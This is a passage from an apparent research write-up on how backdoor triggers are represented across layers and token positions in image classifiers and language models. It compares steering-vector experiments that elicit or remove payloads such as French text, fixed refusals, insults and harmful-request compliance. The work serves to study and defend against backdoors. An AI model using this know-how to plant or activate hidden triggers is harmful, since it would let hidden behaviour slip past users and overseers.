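For WaNet and BPP, the similarity jumps at layer 6, about halfway through the model. Adversarial images classified into other categories show no jump for WaNet and only a small similarity for BPP. So by layer 6, r_l seems to represent a state that pixel changes other than the trigger can also produce. For BadNet, the similarity rises only near the output, which Karayalçin et al. mostly attribute to the model classifying the images into the target category.

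More generally, if r_l mainly represents the target category in late layers, adding it there will elicit that category whether or not the model has a backdoor. One could measure how much of the late-layer effect this explains by adding a vector averaged from ordinary images of the target category to a model without a backdoor.

### How the signal changes with depth

The image results suggest an account with early, middle and late stages. The circuit that researchers traced in the Gaperon models gives this account some support in language models.

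In the early layers, the signal is spread over the trigger's tokens. In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, restoring the original activations at all nine positions of the French trigger in a corrupted prompt brought back nearly all of the 8B model's preference for French, even at layer 0. Restoring only the last position had little effect before layers 3 to 7. A vector built at that position in layer 0 would contain only the last piece of the last Latin word.

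The early stage may end at a similar layer in models of different depths. Lasnier and colleagues found that the trigger signal forms within the first 4 to 7 layers of the 24B Gaperon model and within the first 7.5% to 12.5% of the 8B model's depth, or roughly layers 2 to 4. They suggest that recognition always happens in the earliest layers, regardless of the model's depth. But the signal forms slightly later in the larger model, and two models are too few to establish a rule. If the suggestion is right, comparing models by percentage of depth will make deeper models appear to recognize triggers sooner.

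In the middle layers, one position holds the combined signal and many later layers can still act on it, so these layers should be the best place to build and add a vector at a single position. In the 8B Gaperon model, this stage lasts from about layer 8 to layer 30, and no MLP in those layers contributes positively to the preference for French.

The state in the middle layers may not be specific to the backdoor. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) compares activations at layers 1, 11, 21 and 31 for backdoors that make models comply with harmful requests. It reports that the trigger moves the activations for harmful requests away from those for other harmful requests and toward those for harmless ones. A difference-of-means vector built from such activations might mostly represent "this request is harmless". Adding it could then also make the model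 from before backdoor training comply with harmful requests.

Near the output, the model is already choosing words. After the last layer, it scores each possible next token t by comparing the activation with that token's output vector, u_t. Leaving aside rescaling, adding a·v at this point changes the score by

a·(u_t · v)

The change is the same for every prompt, so the vector can only make certain words more or less likely. For a fixed refusal, these would include its first word. For the French trigger, they would be common French words, as Antoun and colleagues found for the best last-layer feature.

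Adding the vector at a late layer also gives it little chance to influence later tokens, because it can reach them only through attention in the layers above. If it is added after the last layer, it can directly change only the next token, and the rest of the payload would have to follow from that token. This may be enough to produce a memorized sentence, but not a security flaw 100 tokens into a program.

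### Why the token position matters

A language model writes one token at a time and can attend to the real trigger again at each step, whereas an image classifier produces a single answer. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* reports that moving the trigger within the prompt has minimal effect on the response, as one would expect if the model can attend to it at any position.

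In the vision models, subtracting the trigger vector at all tokens restored the correct category more than twice as often as subtracting it only at [CLS]. Attention may likewise copy the trigger's signal from the image patches back to [CLS] after a subtraction there, which could explain the difference.

A vector added once, at one position, leaves a much smaller trace for later tokens. An attention head's output is an average of the values at earlier positions and its own, with weights that sum to 1. If w_p is the weight on position p and W_V is the matrix that turns activations into values, adding a·v at that position changes the head's output by about

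w_p · a · W_V·v

Adding the same vector v, scaled by a, at every position changes an attention head's output by a·W_V·v, because the attention weights sum to 1. This ignores rescaling and assumes that the attention weights stay the same. If a new token gives position p 2% of its attention in that head, adding the vector only at p has 2% of the effect of adding it everywhere.

Real trigger tokens can receive a larger share of attention because training has led certain heads to attend to them. In layers 3 and 4 of the 8B Gaperon model, the last trigger token gives some of the trigger's tokens about 10% to 12% of its attention each. When the trigger is scrambled, attention is spread out with no clear pattern.

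An experimenter therefore has to choose between three main placements, and they test different things.

Yu and colleagues added the vector at the last prompt token. This is the narrowest test of whether a state at the end of the prompt can start the payload. It works best when the payload is a fixed sentence or a one-word label. If an open-ended payload fails to appear, the vector may be wrong, or its influence may have faded before the payload was due.

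Adding the vector at **all prompt tokens** keeps it available to attention from many positions, which is closer to having a trigger in the prompt. Qin and colleagues added their trained vectors throughout the user's message. But a real trigger cannot affect any token before it. If the trigger comes at the end of a 50-token prompt, adding a vector at all 50 tokens changes dozens of positions that the trigger would not have changed.

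The all-token vectors for images avoid part of this problem, because each token has its own average shift. With the usual input size of 224 by 224 pixels, this kind of vision transformer has 197 tokens with 768 coordinates each, so the all-token vector contains 151,296 numbers, compared with 768 for [CLS] alone. Averaging position by position makes much less sense for text prompts, because they vary in length and the words at position 12 in two prompts have no special relation to each other. Repeating one vector at every prompt token is cruder, and the 93.7% average for images doesn't show how well it would work.

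Adding the vector at every generated token keeps its influence from fading, which could help elicit payloads such as French text or vulnerable code. It may also force a payload that the trigger state would not sustain by itself. A vector built at the last prompt token can contain a push to begin the payload, and applying that push at every step might make the model restart "I am sorry" instead of finishing the sentence. A vector built from response tokens would avoid this but carry more of the payload's wording.

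A fair comparison of placements would use the same vector and model throughout and try several coefficients for each placement, since the same coefficient has a much larger total effect at 50 positions than at a single position. Scoring the first few output tokens separately from the rest would show whether a placement starts the payload, sustains it, or does both.

### How the account fits the language-model results

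The table gives one result from each of four language-model studies. Its last column is the layer number divided by the total number of layers. Some software counts layers from zero, which could change a value in that column by about 3 percentage points.

| Study and model | Payload | Vector | Operation | Where applied | Layer | Share of depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues, Llama-2-7B | Fixed refusal | Summed outputs of 32 heads | Added | Last prompt token | 3 of 32 | 9% |
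| *Why Attack Success Rate Gives a False Picture of Backdoor Removal*, Llama-2-7B | Fixed refusal | Summed outputs of 32 heads | Subtracted | Last prompt token | 11 of 32 | 34% |
| Antoun and colleagues, Gaperon 8B | French | One SAE feature | Added | Clean English passages | 15 of 32 | 47% |
| Kim and colleagues, Gemma-3-4B | "You are stupid!" | Difference of means over response tokens | Removed from weights | Every token | 12 to 34 of 34 | 35% to 100% |

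The French result fits the account best, because the researchers took the feature from the same layer where they added it, and that layer is well inside the range where one position carries the signal. Features at layer 26 were much less effective. The earlier patching experiments show that the last trigger position still controls the output at that layer, so the signal must have been present, and the SAE features probably failed to isolate it. Weak steering at a layer is therefore not evidence that the layer lacks the signal.

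Yu and colleagues' vector works best when added at layer 3, which looks too early for the account. But the vector combines attention heads from many layers, so the layer where it works best need not be where a triggered prompt would produce the signal. The vector fails when added after layer 27, which fits the account, since few layers remain to process it or pass it on to later tokens.

The best layer for subtraction depends on the scoring. Grading the answers for quality moved it from layer 20 to layer 11, or by 28% of the model's depth. Kim and colleagues' range provides the least evidence about location because they edited all of its layers together. Their result shows that removing the direction across the range works, but any one of the layers might have contributed little.

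None of the four rows directly tests the early stage. Doing so would require repeating the vision experiment in a language model, computing a new difference-of-means vector at every layer and adding it at the layer and position it came from. If the account is right, then in the 8B Gaperon model a vector built at the last trigger token and added at the end of a clean passage should do little at layers 0 to 2 and become effective over layers 3 to 7. Success at layer 0 would count against the account, because at that layer the last trigger token's activation does not yet contain information about the rest of the trigger.
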